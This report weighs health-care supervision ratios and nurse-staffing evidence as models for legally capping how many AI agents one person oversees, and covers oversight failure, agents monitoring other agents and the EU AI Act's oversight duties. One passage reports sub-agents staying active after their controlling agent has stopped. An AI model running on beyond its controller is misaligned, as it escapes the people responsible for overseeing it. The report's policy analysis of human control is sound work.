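# Legal limits on how many people or patients one professional may oversee, as models for limiting how many AI agents one person supervises

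## What supervision ratios limit, and why they are proposed for AI agents

A supervision ratio is a legal limit on how many workers or cases one professional may oversee at a time. Such limits are common in American health care. Several US states cap the number of physician assistants (clinicians who examine, diagnose and prescribe under an arrangement with a doctor) whom one physician may supervise, and many cap the number of technicians who may prepare prescriptions under one pharmacist. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, recognizes an anesthesiologist as directing at most four anesthetics at once. The premise is that a supervisor's attention is limited, so past some number the supervisor still signs for the work but no longer knows much about it.

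AI agents have brought the same worry to other kinds of work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting without a person approving each step. One person can start many agents at once. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other national agencies, describes the risk that agents start further agents in chains that operators do not always see. Legislators have often responded by requiring human oversight. California, for example, now bars employers from using AI to fire or discipline workers without human oversight, according to Kobie (2026), in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. Such a requirement does little if the person responsible has several hundred other decisions to approve the same day.

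*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight failure" for cases where harmful or incorrect outcomes go through "despite a supervisor being nominally responsible for catching them". The paper gives two causes that operate even when an organization has full access to its own system. The first is the volume of agent activity, which produces fatigue and automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes. The second is that when several agents hand work to one another, the reasoning behind the result is scattered across the handoffs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the material a supervisor would have to read is dense, long and quickly produced, and that it sits in components that can change or disappear before anyone looks at them.

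*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes agents as exceeding the "span of control" of the person who is legally answerable for them. It finds that this mismatch already strains accountability when one person oversees one agent. The mismatch becomes acute when one person answers for many. Even a cap of one agent per person would therefore leave some of the problem in place, so the case for a cap has to be that it keeps the problem from getting much worse.

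Companies already use agents to monitor other agents. The share of Anthropic's agent sessions spent managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months, according to Neely (2026), cited in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, which warns that one company's internal data is a thin basis for a general rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects to relying on monitoring agents because they face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and because spotting a problem does not by itself prevent it.

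### Where the idea of a number comes from

Business writers proposed a ratio before lawmakers did. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (April 2025) proposed a new management metric, the "human-agent ratio", based on how many agents a role or task needs and how many people those agents need to guide them. Microsoft argues that having too few agents per person wastes both, while having too many overwhelms people's capacity for judgment and brings business risk and burnout. It calls the right ratio "task-specific" and gives no figure for any task. The report is based partly on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, in which 36% of leaders and 21% of employees expected managing agents to become part of their job within five years.

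Microsoft sells AI agents, and its ratio is a tool for getting the most out of them. A legal limit would have a different purpose, and would constrain a company only when it wanted to assign more agents to each person than the limit allowed. Still, it is useful that a vendor concedes that one person can have too many agents.

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, comes closest to proposing a legal number. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that large swarms of agents "should be outlawed" because a human can stay in the loop only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He offers no measurement to support that figure. His position is stricter than a ratio, because he thinks that above a certain size even a group of people couldn't follow what the agents are doing. His example is a run in which OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes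 problem in mathematics, which they solved. Davenport would not permit that run even with 1,000 supervisors, which would satisfy a cap of ten agents each.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that even where effective oversight is possible, it can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for having agents, which is that they work on their own. A cap low enough to restrict how many agents a person supervises deliberately gives up some of that benefit. The professions have long accepted a similar loss for certain kinds of work, and their experience is the best available guide to what such limits achieve.

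### Caseloads, delegates and control of the work

People use the word "ratio" for rules with different purposes. A caseload limit restricts the work that a professional does personally. In California, for example, a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward may have at most five patients, and that nurse gives the drugs, takes the readings and notices when a patient has become confused.

A delegate is a person, or by extension an AI agent, who does work under another's supervision. The law limits how many delegates one physician may answer for. A physician with four physician assistants does not see most of the assistants' patients, and may learn about a case only from the chart or when an assistant asks for help.

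Some professions set no numerical limit on supervision. In the United States, an engineer may seal a set of drawings only after being in "responsible charge" of them, which means having directly controlled and personally supervised the work. The engineer may have any number of assistants, and the licensing board judges afterwards whether the engineer actually controlled the work.

A nurse-to-patient limit is therefore not a supervision ratio, even though both are written as two numbers with a colon. The large body of nursing research on patient numbers and outcomes can show what happens when one person's attention is spread over more cases. It provides little evidence of how well a person checks someone else's work, so its findings can't be applied directly to AI agents. How demanding it is to check delegated work depends on how often the delegate errs, whether the errors show in the finished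 work, and how long the supervisor has to step in. The time to step in can matter more than the other two. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites studies of people supervising several remote systems at once, in which the time available to intervene was among the strongest predictors of a successful takeover, often stronger than the operator's experience.

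The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. Much of nursing is watching for the one patient in five who is getting worse, and someone monitoring running agents on a screen does something similar. Someone who reads an agent's finished contract the next morning is closer to a physician reviewing an assistant's charts. The relevant body of evidence depends on how the person overseeing the agents spends their time.

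Human delegates also have safeguards such as a license, years of training, and a career to lose. Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official of the US Food and Drug Administration, has responded to proposals to license medical AI agents as if they were clinicians. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), he calls an agent "a technology product sold for profit" and says it can affect the health of more people in a day than any licensed clinician. If that is right, supervising four agents is not the same load as supervising four physician assistants, and a limit of four that legislators chose for people is no particular reason to choose four for agents.

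### Notation

In a ratio with the supervisor first, 1:4 means one supervisor and four people, cases or agents. The phrase "higher ratio" is ambiguous. As a fraction, 1:4 is higher than 1:8, but in ordinary speech the nurse with eight patients has the higher ratio, and writers use the phrase both ways. "More patients per nurse" and "more delegates per supervisor" are clear. Microsoft's "human-agent ratio" is also ambiguous, because the name alone doesn't show whether a company that raises it is adding people or agents. The legal counterpart for AI would be an agents-per-supervisor cap, a rule limiting how many agents, or how much agent work, one person may be responsible for overseeing at a time.

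### What AI law requires so far

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act. The duty applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those that are part of products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A company's coding agents would normally not be in either group.

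For systems inside the scope, *Article 14* (European Commission) requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Its overseers must be able to understand its limits, monitor its operation, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or an equivalent. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

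Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee. The one number in Article 14 is a minimum number of people per decision. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with an exception for some police and border uses. The article doesn't limit how many matches each person may confirm, so two people who each confirmed a thousand a day would meet this minimum.

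A regulator might argue that the Act's general wording effectively caps how many agents one person may oversee, because someone with 500 running agents cannot "duly monitor" any of them, and a deployer who assigns 500 has not given the "necessary support". The Act would then resemble the engineering rule, a standard of real control that an authority applies case by case. But Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider could create a binding cap for its customers by including a maximum number of agents per overseer in those instructions. Neither article requires providers to set one, and a company that charges by usage has little reason to do so voluntarily.

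Nobody has tested these readings under the Act, because the duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

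By early December 2026, no law or official guidance outside Europe was known to set a number of agents per person either. Officials have preferred to specify which actions need a human decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents take no high-impact action without prior human approval, and that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. A global financial watchdog wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Some financial regulators doubt the value of having a human approver at all. In May, Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability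 Board had suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, issued by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, is more detailed. Its human-oversight section sets no agents-per-person figure. It recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and regular audits of the people who give the approvals. A supervisor who almost never rejects anything may be rubber-stamping, and one who answers very fast may be tired or have stopped reading. These audits are closer in purpose to a cap than a list of triggers is, because they can reveal signs of overload, though only after it has set in.

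One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can ration human attention without counting agents. Dayos, a business software firm, scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer's involvement, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

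*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that as agents carry out longer chains of action, it becomes "impossible for humans to approve each action". It favors human decisions at defined points, matched to how risky and how reversible the action is. These triggers determine which actions reach a human, but they don't limit how many one person must review, and a firm can double its agents without hiring another approver. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests platform-level limits on how many sub-agents may run at once, chiefly to contain the damage when some stay active after their controlling agent has stopped. These limits don't cap one person's workload either, because they apply to the platform regardless of how many people supervise it.

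### Reading the evidence on staffing and supervision

Whether a numerical limit does any good is an empirical question, and the studies that bear on it rely on a few statistical ideas.

An odds ratio compares how likely an outcome is in two situations, and a ratio of 1 means there is no difference. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 surgical patients die in hospitals where each nurse has four patients. The odds of death are 20 to 980, or about 0.0204. If a study finds an odds ratio of 1.10 for each additional patient per nurse, the odds at five patients are 1.10 times as large, or about 0.0224, which corresponds to about 22 deaths per 1,000 patients.

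An odds ratio of 1.10 means a roughly 10% higher risk only when the outcome is rare. If half of all patients had the outcome to begin with, the same odds ratio would raise the share to only about 52%. An odds ratio given per patient also compounds. Going from four patients per nurse to eight multiplies the odds by 1.10 four times, or by 1.46 in total, and deaths in the example rise from 20 to 29 per 1,000. That calculation assumes that the eighth patient raises the odds by the same factor as the fifth, which a study may not have checked.

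The main reason to distrust a simple comparison is confounding, in which another factor influences both staffing and outcomes. Hospitals with fewer patients per nurse may also be richer, with better equipment and more doctors, so their patients would do better anyway. Confounding can also have the opposite effect, because managers put more nurses where patients are sickest, which can make generous staffing appear to increase deaths. Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, such as age and diagnosis, but can do little about the rest. Comparing companies by how many AI agents each person supervises would have the same flaw, because companies that assign fewer agents per person are probably more cautious in other ways too.

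A before-and-after comparison with a control group, which economists call difference-in-differences, deals with part of this. Suppose a state limits patients per nurse and deaths there then fall from 20 to 17 per 1,000. Over the same years, deaths in neighboring states without the law fall from 21 to 19 per 1,000. Medicine was improving everywhere, so the law did not cause the whole drop of three. Subtracting the neighbors' drop of two leaves an estimated effect of one death per 1,000. Lasting differences between the states, such as wealth, cancel out because the method compares only changes in death rates.

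The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in parallel without the law. Researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier years, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the pattern would have continued. If the state also opened new intensive care units in the year the law took effect, the estimate would wrongly include their benefit in the law's effect. If hospitals hired nurses early because they expected the law, part of the improvement would fall in the "before" period and the estimate would understate the law's effect.

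## How patients fare when each nurse has more of them

Much of the case for limiting nurses' workloads goes back to a 2002 study of surgical patients in Pennsylvania. In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, Aiken, Clarke and colleagues reported that these patients were more likely to die in hospitals where each nurse had more patients. The researchers asked 10,184 nurses in 168 hospitals how many patients they had looked after on their last shift, and averaged the answers for each hospital. The averages ranged from four to eight patients per nurse. They then compared these averages with the records of 232,342 people who had general, orthopedic or vascular surgery in 1998 and 1999.

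Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 14% higher odds of death within 30 days of admission. The figure fell to 9% after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, and to 7% (an odds ratio of 1.07) after they also adjusted for each hospital's size, teaching role and technology. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 1.03 to 1.12. Measured differences between patients and hospitals therefore accounted for half of the raw association, and unmeasured differences may account for some of the rest.

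In the study, 2.0% of patients died. If that were the death rate with four patients per nurse, going to eight would multiply the odds of death by 1.07 four times, or by 1.31 in total, and raise the rate to about 2.6%, or six more deaths per 1,000 patients. Aiken and colleagues estimated 5.0 more deaths per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 2.4 to 7.6. Their estimate is lower because most of the hospitals had more than four patients per nurse, so the death rate at four would have been somewhat below the 2.0% average.

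The researchers also measured "failure to rescue", meaning death after a treatable complication such as pneumonia or shock. About 23% of the patients had a major complication, and 8.4% of those patients died. Each additional patient per nurse was again associated with 7% higher odds of death. The researchers assumed that anyone who died had had a complication, even if the records showed none, so this result and the one for all patients count the same 4,535 deaths and don't independently confirm each other. Still, patients with complications died more often where nurses had more patients, which fits the researchers' view that nurses save lives by noticing early when someone is getting worse.

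Nurses with more patients were also more likely to be burned out. The odds of burnout were 23% higher for each additional patient, which makes them 2.29 times as high for nurses with eight patients as for nurses with four. The researchers concluded that nurses with eight patients would be 2.29 times as likely to be burned out, but this overstates the difference because burnout was common, reported by 43% of the nurses. If 43% of nurses with four patients were burned out, multiplying the odds by 2.29 would raise the share to 63%, or about one and a half times as many.

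Only 52% of the nurses who received the survey answered it, although those who did resembled the Pennsylvania nurses in a national sample. A bigger weakness is that the study compared different hospitals at a single point in time. Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out the reverse explanation, that bad outcomes lead to low staffing, which might happen if nurses leave hospitals where patients do badly.

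### Comparing a ward with itself

Later researchers dealt with much of this problem by comparing a ward's short-staffed days with its other days. A ward's building, specialty and equipment stay the same from day to day, so they can't be the reason if more of its patients die after short-staffed days.

In *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011) compared staffing with deaths shift by shift for 197,961 admissions at one American medical center. Each shift on which a patient's unit was at least eight nursing hours below its target was associated with a 2% higher risk of death for that patient. The center generally met its staffing targets, and its death rate was 39% lower than expected from its patients' diagnoses, so the result does not come from a failing hospital. Each shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges was associated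 with a 4% higher risk, and a limit on patients per nurse doesn't account for that work.

Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, followed 138,133 patients on 32 general wards of an English hospital trust. For each of a patient's first five days, they checked whether the ward had fewer registered-nurse hours per patient than its own average. Each day below average was associated with a 3% higher hazard of death, the rate at which patients still in the hospital die. That is a small increase for one day, but patients averaged 1.93 such days in their first five. None of the other explanations the researchers tested, including weekends, influenza, and sicker patients arriving on short-staffed days, accounted for the result.

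*Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) used the 2017 rosters of 53 wards in three hospitals run by a different trust. At least one patient died on 6.2% of the 19,287 ward-days (one ward on one day) in the study. The average ward planned for about 12 registered nurses a day, each working a 12-hour shift, and one more such shift was associated with 9.6% lower odds of a death that day. The confidence interval ran from about 0.3% to 18%, so the true effect could be very small. It could also be larger than the estimate if managers try harder to fill shifts when patients are sicker.

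Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues studied 77,289 admissions to 82 wards in nine Japanese hospitals (*Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, 2026). They classed a patient as understaffed if nursing hours per day during the stay averaged less than the ward's median for the year. They paired understaffed patients with adequately staffed ones of similar age, diagnosis and severity of illness. In the 28,846 pairs, 3.1% of the understaffed patients died in the hospital, compared with 2.8% of the others. The understaffed patients also returned within 30 days more often (11.2% compared with 10.5%) and stayed longer (14.6 days compared with 13.8).

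The paired groups differed only slightly in staffing. They received about 4.1 and 4.5 nursing hours per patient per day, or roughly 5.9 and 5.3 patients per nurse around the clock. The matched death rates imply an odds ratio of about 1.13 for that difference of half a patient, and a separate regression by the same researchers gave 1.22. Both imply a larger effect per added patient than the Pennsylvania result. The effect may be larger in Japan, but confounding is also possible, because the paired patients could come from different wards. Before matching, 20% of patients in the understaffed group had arrived by ambulance, against 16% of the others, so the understaffed group was probably sicker. Matching corrects only for differences that appear in the records.

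Morioka and colleagues found no link between deaths or readmissions and understaffing on evening and night shifts. They suggest that day staffing matters more because nurses do most discharge planning during the day, but they say that 82 wards may have been too few to detect an effect at night.

None of these researchers changed staffing levels experimentally, so Queensland's before-and-after study of its staffing law carries particular weight. Still, results from three countries point in the same direction when each ward's staffing is compared with its usual level, and that agreement is hard to explain away.

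The studies also suggest that the effect of additional staff depends on who they are, which a plain headcount ignores. In the 2018 study, Griffiths and colleagues found more deaths both when wards had fewer nursing assistants than usual and when they had more. Zaranko and colleagues found that an additional senior nurse had 2.2 times the effect of an additional junior one. They found no significant benefit from support workers or agency nurses, but their estimate for agency nurses was close to the one for regular nurses, so this is weak evidence that the two differ. *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence from 626,313 admissions. When hospitals filled gaps with temporary staff, the risk of death fell but stayed above its normal level.

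### Missed care

The usual explanation for these results is missed care, which is necessary care that nurses delay or leave undone because they run out of time. A nurse with eight patients may skip a round of observations and so not notice a patient's falling blood pressure until the next round.

Almost all the studies reviewed in *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* found more missed care where there were fewer nurses. Nurses more often reported skipping planning and communication than clinical care, though reports of missed monitoring were still common. Every study relied on subjective measures, mostly nurses' recollections. A nurse who feels overworked may remember more omissions, which would exaggerate the link.

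Researchers use mediation analysis to test whether missed care helps explain the link between staffing and deaths. They check whether nurses with more patients miss more care, whether more patients die where nurses miss more care, and whether the link between staffing and deaths shrinks after adjusting for missed care. If the link shrinks, missed care may account for part of the effect.

Jane Ball led a study that combined nurse surveys with the records of 422,730 surgical patients in 300 hospitals across nine European countries. Each 10% increase in care left undone was associated with a 16% increase in the likelihood of death after common surgery (University of Southampton, 2017). Ball called missed care the "missing link" between staffing and deaths. The design can't fully support that, because it compares hospitals at a single point in time, and a badly managed hospital might have both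 more missed care and more deaths for other reasons. In *Rationing of Nursing Care and Its Relationship with Nurse Staffing*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2019) found that a similar explanation fitted data from 7,802 nurse surveys and 5,430 patient surveys. Both studies are also limited by their reliance on what people reported.

There is some evidence of nonfatal harm. *What impact does nursing care left undone have on patient outcomes?* reviewed 14 studies, seven of which linked missed care to at least one bad outcome, such as medication errors, urinary tract infections or falls.

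Overload plausibly leads even a conscientious nurse to miss some care. The nurse still finishes the shift, but the missed work is mostly checks, and skipped checks leave little trace when nothing goes wrong. Someone who approves the output of too many AI agents could skip checks in much the same way.

### Nurses or doctors?

Hospitals with more nurses tend to have more doctors too, and the doctors may be the reason fewer patients die. Dall'Ora, Rubbo and colleagues (2023), in *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, reviewed the 12 studies they could find that measured nurses alongside another profession. Only seven found a statistically significant link (one that chance alone would seldom produce) between more registered nurses and fewer deaths, and none found a significant link with more deaths. The review left out the many studies that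 measured only nursing staff, including the Pennsylvania study.

The count of seven out of twelve is crude in both directions. One of the seven is a Danish study in which wards with more nursing hours had fewer deaths, but comparing each ward with itself over time showed no significant benefit. One of the other five, *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* (Griffiths, Ball and colleagues, 2016), found no significant link when it divided each English trust's occupied beds by all the nurses the trust employed. It did find a link for medical patients when it used the number of patients that ward nurses in 31 trusts reported having. Death rates were 20% lower in trusts averaging six or fewer patients per nurse than in trusts averaging more than ten. Adjusting for doctor and support worker staffing, and for the trusts' size and teaching status, reduced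 the difference to 11%.

Other English data show a bigger drop. In *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, which covered 138 trusts, each additional occupied bed per nurse was associated with a 33% higher death rate when the researchers looked at nurses alone. When they included other staff groups, the figure fell to 7% and was no longer statistically significant. Nurses may still make a difference, because beds per nurse and beds per doctor had a correlation of 0.72 in the 2016 data, where 1 would mean they rise and fall in perfect step, and statistics can't cleanly separate the effects of two measures so closely linked.

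Comparisons between hospitals therefore probably attribute some of the doctors' effect on patients to nurses. This is less of a problem in the ward studies, since the number of doctors a hospital employs does not change from one day to the next. It could still affect them, because they did not count the doctors on duty, who may also be scarce on days when nurses are.

### A slope or a threshold

Aiken and colleagues looked for a number of patients per nurse beyond which deaths suddenly rise, which would be the easiest cap to defend, but did not find one. Between four and eight patients per nurse, each additional patient made about the same difference to deaths. The researchers said their results did not show whether there was a maximum that hospitals should not exceed. They also could not estimate the effect of ten patients per nurse, a level that hospital groups had proposed in California,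 because too few Pennsylvania hospitals had that many. In their 2018 study, Griffiths and colleagues also tested for a curve, but found a straight-line relationship between registered nurse staffing and deaths, with no threshold in the range they observed.

Zaranko and colleagues read their own data differently. They compared days on which a ward fell short of its planned registered-nurse hours by at least a given amount with all its other days:

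| Shortfall in registered-nurse hours | Odds ratio for at least one death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 1.04 | 0.93 to 1.17 |
| 8 or more | 1.06 | 0.94 to 1.20 |
| 12 or more | 1.09 | 0.95 to 1.26 |
| 16 or more | 1.23 | 1.00 to 1.50 |
| 20 or more | 1.26 | 0.98 to 1.62 |
| 24 or more | 1.37 | 1.01 to 1.85 |

The result first becomes statistically significant, though barely, at 16 hours, which is more than one nurse's 12-hour shift. The researchers see this as consistent with a threshold, where a team can cope with one missing nurse but not two. But the odds ratio rises at every step, and the confidence intervals for 12 and 16 hours overlap heavily. A steady increase could produce the same results if the effects at fewer hours were too small to detect in one year of data.

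An intensive-care study in Dall'Ora and colleagues' review shows a similar pattern. The risk of death was 3.5 times as high in units with more than 2.5 patients per nurse as in units with less than one. The estimated risk also rose across the groups in between, from 1.9 to 2.0 to 2.3 times as high, but only the group above 2.5 differed significantly from the lowest.

There is better evidence that the benefit levels off when staffing is generous. In Korea, *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* compared surgical patients' deaths in the month after they left the hospital. The odds of dying were 38% lower in hospitals with fewer than 2.5 beds per nurse than in those with 4.5 or more, and 37% lower in those with 2.5 to 3.4, so the best-staffed group did almost no better than the second-best. An earlier Korean study of deaths inside the hospital did find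 a clear difference between those two groups, so the leveling off may depend on which deaths researchers count. Griffiths and colleagues cite a North American meta-analysis that also found diminishing returns, and suggest that English wards may have too few nurses for the benefit to level off.

Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues (2025) name a safe level in *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*. They studied 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals and divided the nursing hours available to each patient by the hours that the patient's condition required. Patients who had more than 90% of the required hours were 59% less likely to die than the rest. This effect is far larger than any in the ward studies, and I doubt it for two reasons. The researchers chose 90% after seeing where bad outcomes were lowest in the same data, which made them more likely to find a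 difference there. Sicker patients also require more hours, so a very sick patient scores lower than a healthier one even when their nurses are equally busy. The group above 90% therefore probably included many patients who were unlikely to die regardless of staffing.

If the risk rises gradually, no single ratio separates safe from unsafe staffing. A limit of five patients per nurse would prevent more deaths than a limit of six but require more nurses, and a legislature has to decide how much the difference is worth. In 2016 Griffiths and colleagues called the evidence for specific safe ratios "slim", despite the large volume of research. Only two of the trusts they surveyed averaged six or fewer medical patients per nurse, and only two averaged ten or more, so their comparison between the extremes depends on four trusts. The recommended or mandatory levels they listed ranged from four patients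 per nurse on some day shifts to ten at night.

The number of patients per nurse also depends on which nurses are counted. The English trusts had on average 1.5 occupied beds for every registered nurse they employed. In the 31 trusts where researchers surveyed nurses, they reported looking after seven or eight patients each on their last shift. The figures differ because nurses work in shifts, take leave and fill posts away from the wards. A hospital where every ward nurse has eight patients could therefore meet a legal limit of two beds per nurse if the law counted every nurse on the payroll.

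## Fixed nurse-to-patient limits in California and Massachusetts

California was the first US state to limit the number of patients per nurse throughout its general hospitals. The California Nurses Association, the state's main nurses' union, had campaigned for such a limit through the 1990s. One bill died in committee, voters rejected a ballot measure, and Governor Pete Wilson vetoed another bill. Assembly Bill 394 became law in 1999. According to *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?* (Raja, 2023), an early version of the bill contained specific limits, but legislators removed them and told the state health department to set them. The department announced its final limits in July 2003, and the first took effect in January 2004.

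The department had little evidence to base the numbers on. A literature review prepared for it found only a few studies that consistently linked staffing to quality, and none that identified an ideal ratio, according to *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals and Patient Care* (Spetz, Chapman and colleagues, 2009).

### How the California rule works

The limit depends on the type of unit. The main ones are:

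| Type of unit | Most patients per nurse, January 2004 | Most patients per nurse, since 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2 | 2 |
| Labor and delivery (active labor) | 2 | 2 |
| Recovery after anesthesia | 2 | 2 |
| Step-down (between intensive care and a general ward) | 4 | 3 |
| Emergency department | 4 | 4 |
| Pediatrics | 4 | 4 |
| Telemetry (continuous heart monitoring) | 5 | 4 |
| General medical or surgical | 6 | 5 |
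| Psychiatric unit in a general hospital | 6 | 6 |

The limit of five patients per nurse on general wards was due to take effect in January 2005. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration suspended it, but a court overturned the suspension, and the limit began that April.

Hospitals must meet the limits "at all times" and may not average them over a shift or across a unit. With averaging, a ward with two nurses and ten patients would comply with a limit of five even if one nurse had eight patients and the other had two. The limits also apply during breaks. When a nurse with five patients goes to lunch, someone has to take over those patients, and the other nurses on a full ward already have five each. The hospital therefore needs a spare nurse or, as the regulation allows, a manager with up-to-date skills for that unit who can fill in.

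Both registered nurses and licensed vocational nurses count toward the limit. Vocational nurses train for about a year and work under the direction of a registered nurse or a doctor. They may make up as much as half of the licensed nurses on most units. Managers and charge nurses (who run a ward during a shift) count only while they are giving direct care to patients. The nurse who sorts arriving patients in an emergency department does not count. A hospital cannot avoid a unit's limit by giving the unit a different name.

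The limits set minimum staffing. Each hospital must also use a patient classification system to estimate how much nursing each patient needs, and must add staff when patients are sicker than usual. For every shift, it must record the staff required, the staff present and the difference. California had required staffing plans based on patients' needs since 1996, but Raja cites evidence that the plans did little to constrain hospitals, partly because each hospital wrote its own. A company allowed to set its own limit on AI agents per supervisor would be in a similar position.

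### More nursing, fewer beds

Raja compared general medical and surgical wards in 212 hospitals before and after the law. Hospitals that had averaged more than four patients per nurse in these wards in 2000–2002 formed the affected group, and the rest were the control group. The law's limit is five, but Raja divided the hospitals at four because a ward that averages four and a half patients per nurse over a year will sometimes exceed five. Dividing them at five gave similar results.

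By this comparison, which ran to 2010, the law increased nursing time in the affected hospitals by 58 minutes per patient per day, or 21%, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Without that adjustment, the increase was 36 minutes. Two other results suggest that the law caused the increase. Hospitals that had started with the fewest nurses added the most nursing time, and most of the measures Raja checked did not change in intensive care, where California had already required one nurse for every two patients since the 1970s.

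About a third of the extra time came from vocational nurses. The average hourly wage of registered nurses also fell by 3.3% relative to the control hospitals, and Raja thinks this is because the affected hospitals hired younger, more recently licensed nurses. The evidence is indirect, since the hospitals' accounts don't show what individual nurses earned, but the explanation fits national surveys, in which the share of hospital nurses under 35 fell less in California than elsewhere. Raja also cites a study by Munnich that found signs that hospitals had reclassified nurse managers as clinical staff, so some of the measured increase may be relabeling. Hospitals could therefore meet the required headcount without a proportional increase in skill, which matters because the English research found much larger effects from senior nurses than from junior ones.

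Raja found no evidence that the extra nurses replaced doctors or equipment, though nurses probably took over some work from unlicensed aides. The wage bill per patient day rose by about 9%.

The affected hospitals also cut their capacity, leaving them with 16 fewer beds (14%) than they would otherwise have had. The cut came almost immediately and lasted. Raja explains that a bed with a nurse assigned to it had become more expensive, so hospitals kept fewer empty ones. Occupancy on these wards rose to 64%, which left plenty of room on an average day. Discharges fell by an estimated 11%, a large drop but not a statistically significant one, so it is unclear whether anyone lost care. Spare beds are also useful in an emergency, and California relaxed the limits during the COVID-19 pandemic to cope with the surge of patients.

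Another California rule required nursing homes with at least 100 beds to have a registered nurse on duty around the clock. In historical records, homes were 158 times as likely to report 99 beds as 100, according to a working paper by Alden Cheng and Riley League (described in Nordqvist, 2026, *California nursing homes cluster just below a staffing-rule cutoff*). Cheng and League estimate that the rule limited capacity and added little registered-nurse time in the homes that stayed above the cutoff. A ratio of one nurse to five patients has a smaller version of the same problem, since a ward with 25 patients needs five nurses and a ward with 26 needs six.

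### Did patients do better?

Raja studied heart-attack patients up to 2008. In the affected hospitals, their average stay of six days fell by 5%, or about seven hours. Patients may have recovered faster, or hospitals with fewer beds may have sent them home too soon. Discharging patients too soon should have led to more readmissions, but the share readmitted within 30 days did not change significantly. Raja concludes that patients recovered faster because each day of care was better.

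The rate of death in the hospital did not change significantly either. Raja points out that heart-attack patients are more likely to die in intensive care, where the law changed nothing, than on a general ward. The study could also easily have missed a benefit of the size that research on nurses' workloads would predict. By Raja's severity-adjusted measure, the affected hospitals went from about 5.2 patients per nurse to 4.3. If the Pennsylvania finding of 7% higher odds of death per additional patient applied here, the odds of death would fall by about 6%. Raja's best estimate was a 4% fall in the death rate, with a margin of error that included both 6% and zero.

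Earlier studies had found little or no improvement in patient outcomes. Raja cites three studies of the same law, led by Cook (2012), Mark (2013) and Spetz (2013). All three found that nursing time rose, but results were null or mixed across outcomes such as pressure ulcers, infections, blood clots in the lungs, sepsis after surgery and failure to rescue. A 2009 report by Spetz and colleagues, which covered 410 hospitals, also found no evident effect on safety. Deaths from pneumonia and failure to rescue declined, but they had been declining since well before 2004.

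Raja's explanation is that the earlier researchers looked at outcomes only up to 2006, when many of the new nurses were still learning their jobs. In Raja's data, hospital stays for heart attacks were 2.6% shorter in the first year, which was not statistically significant, and 6.9% shorter after three years. This fits separate research on how nurses improve with time on the same unit.

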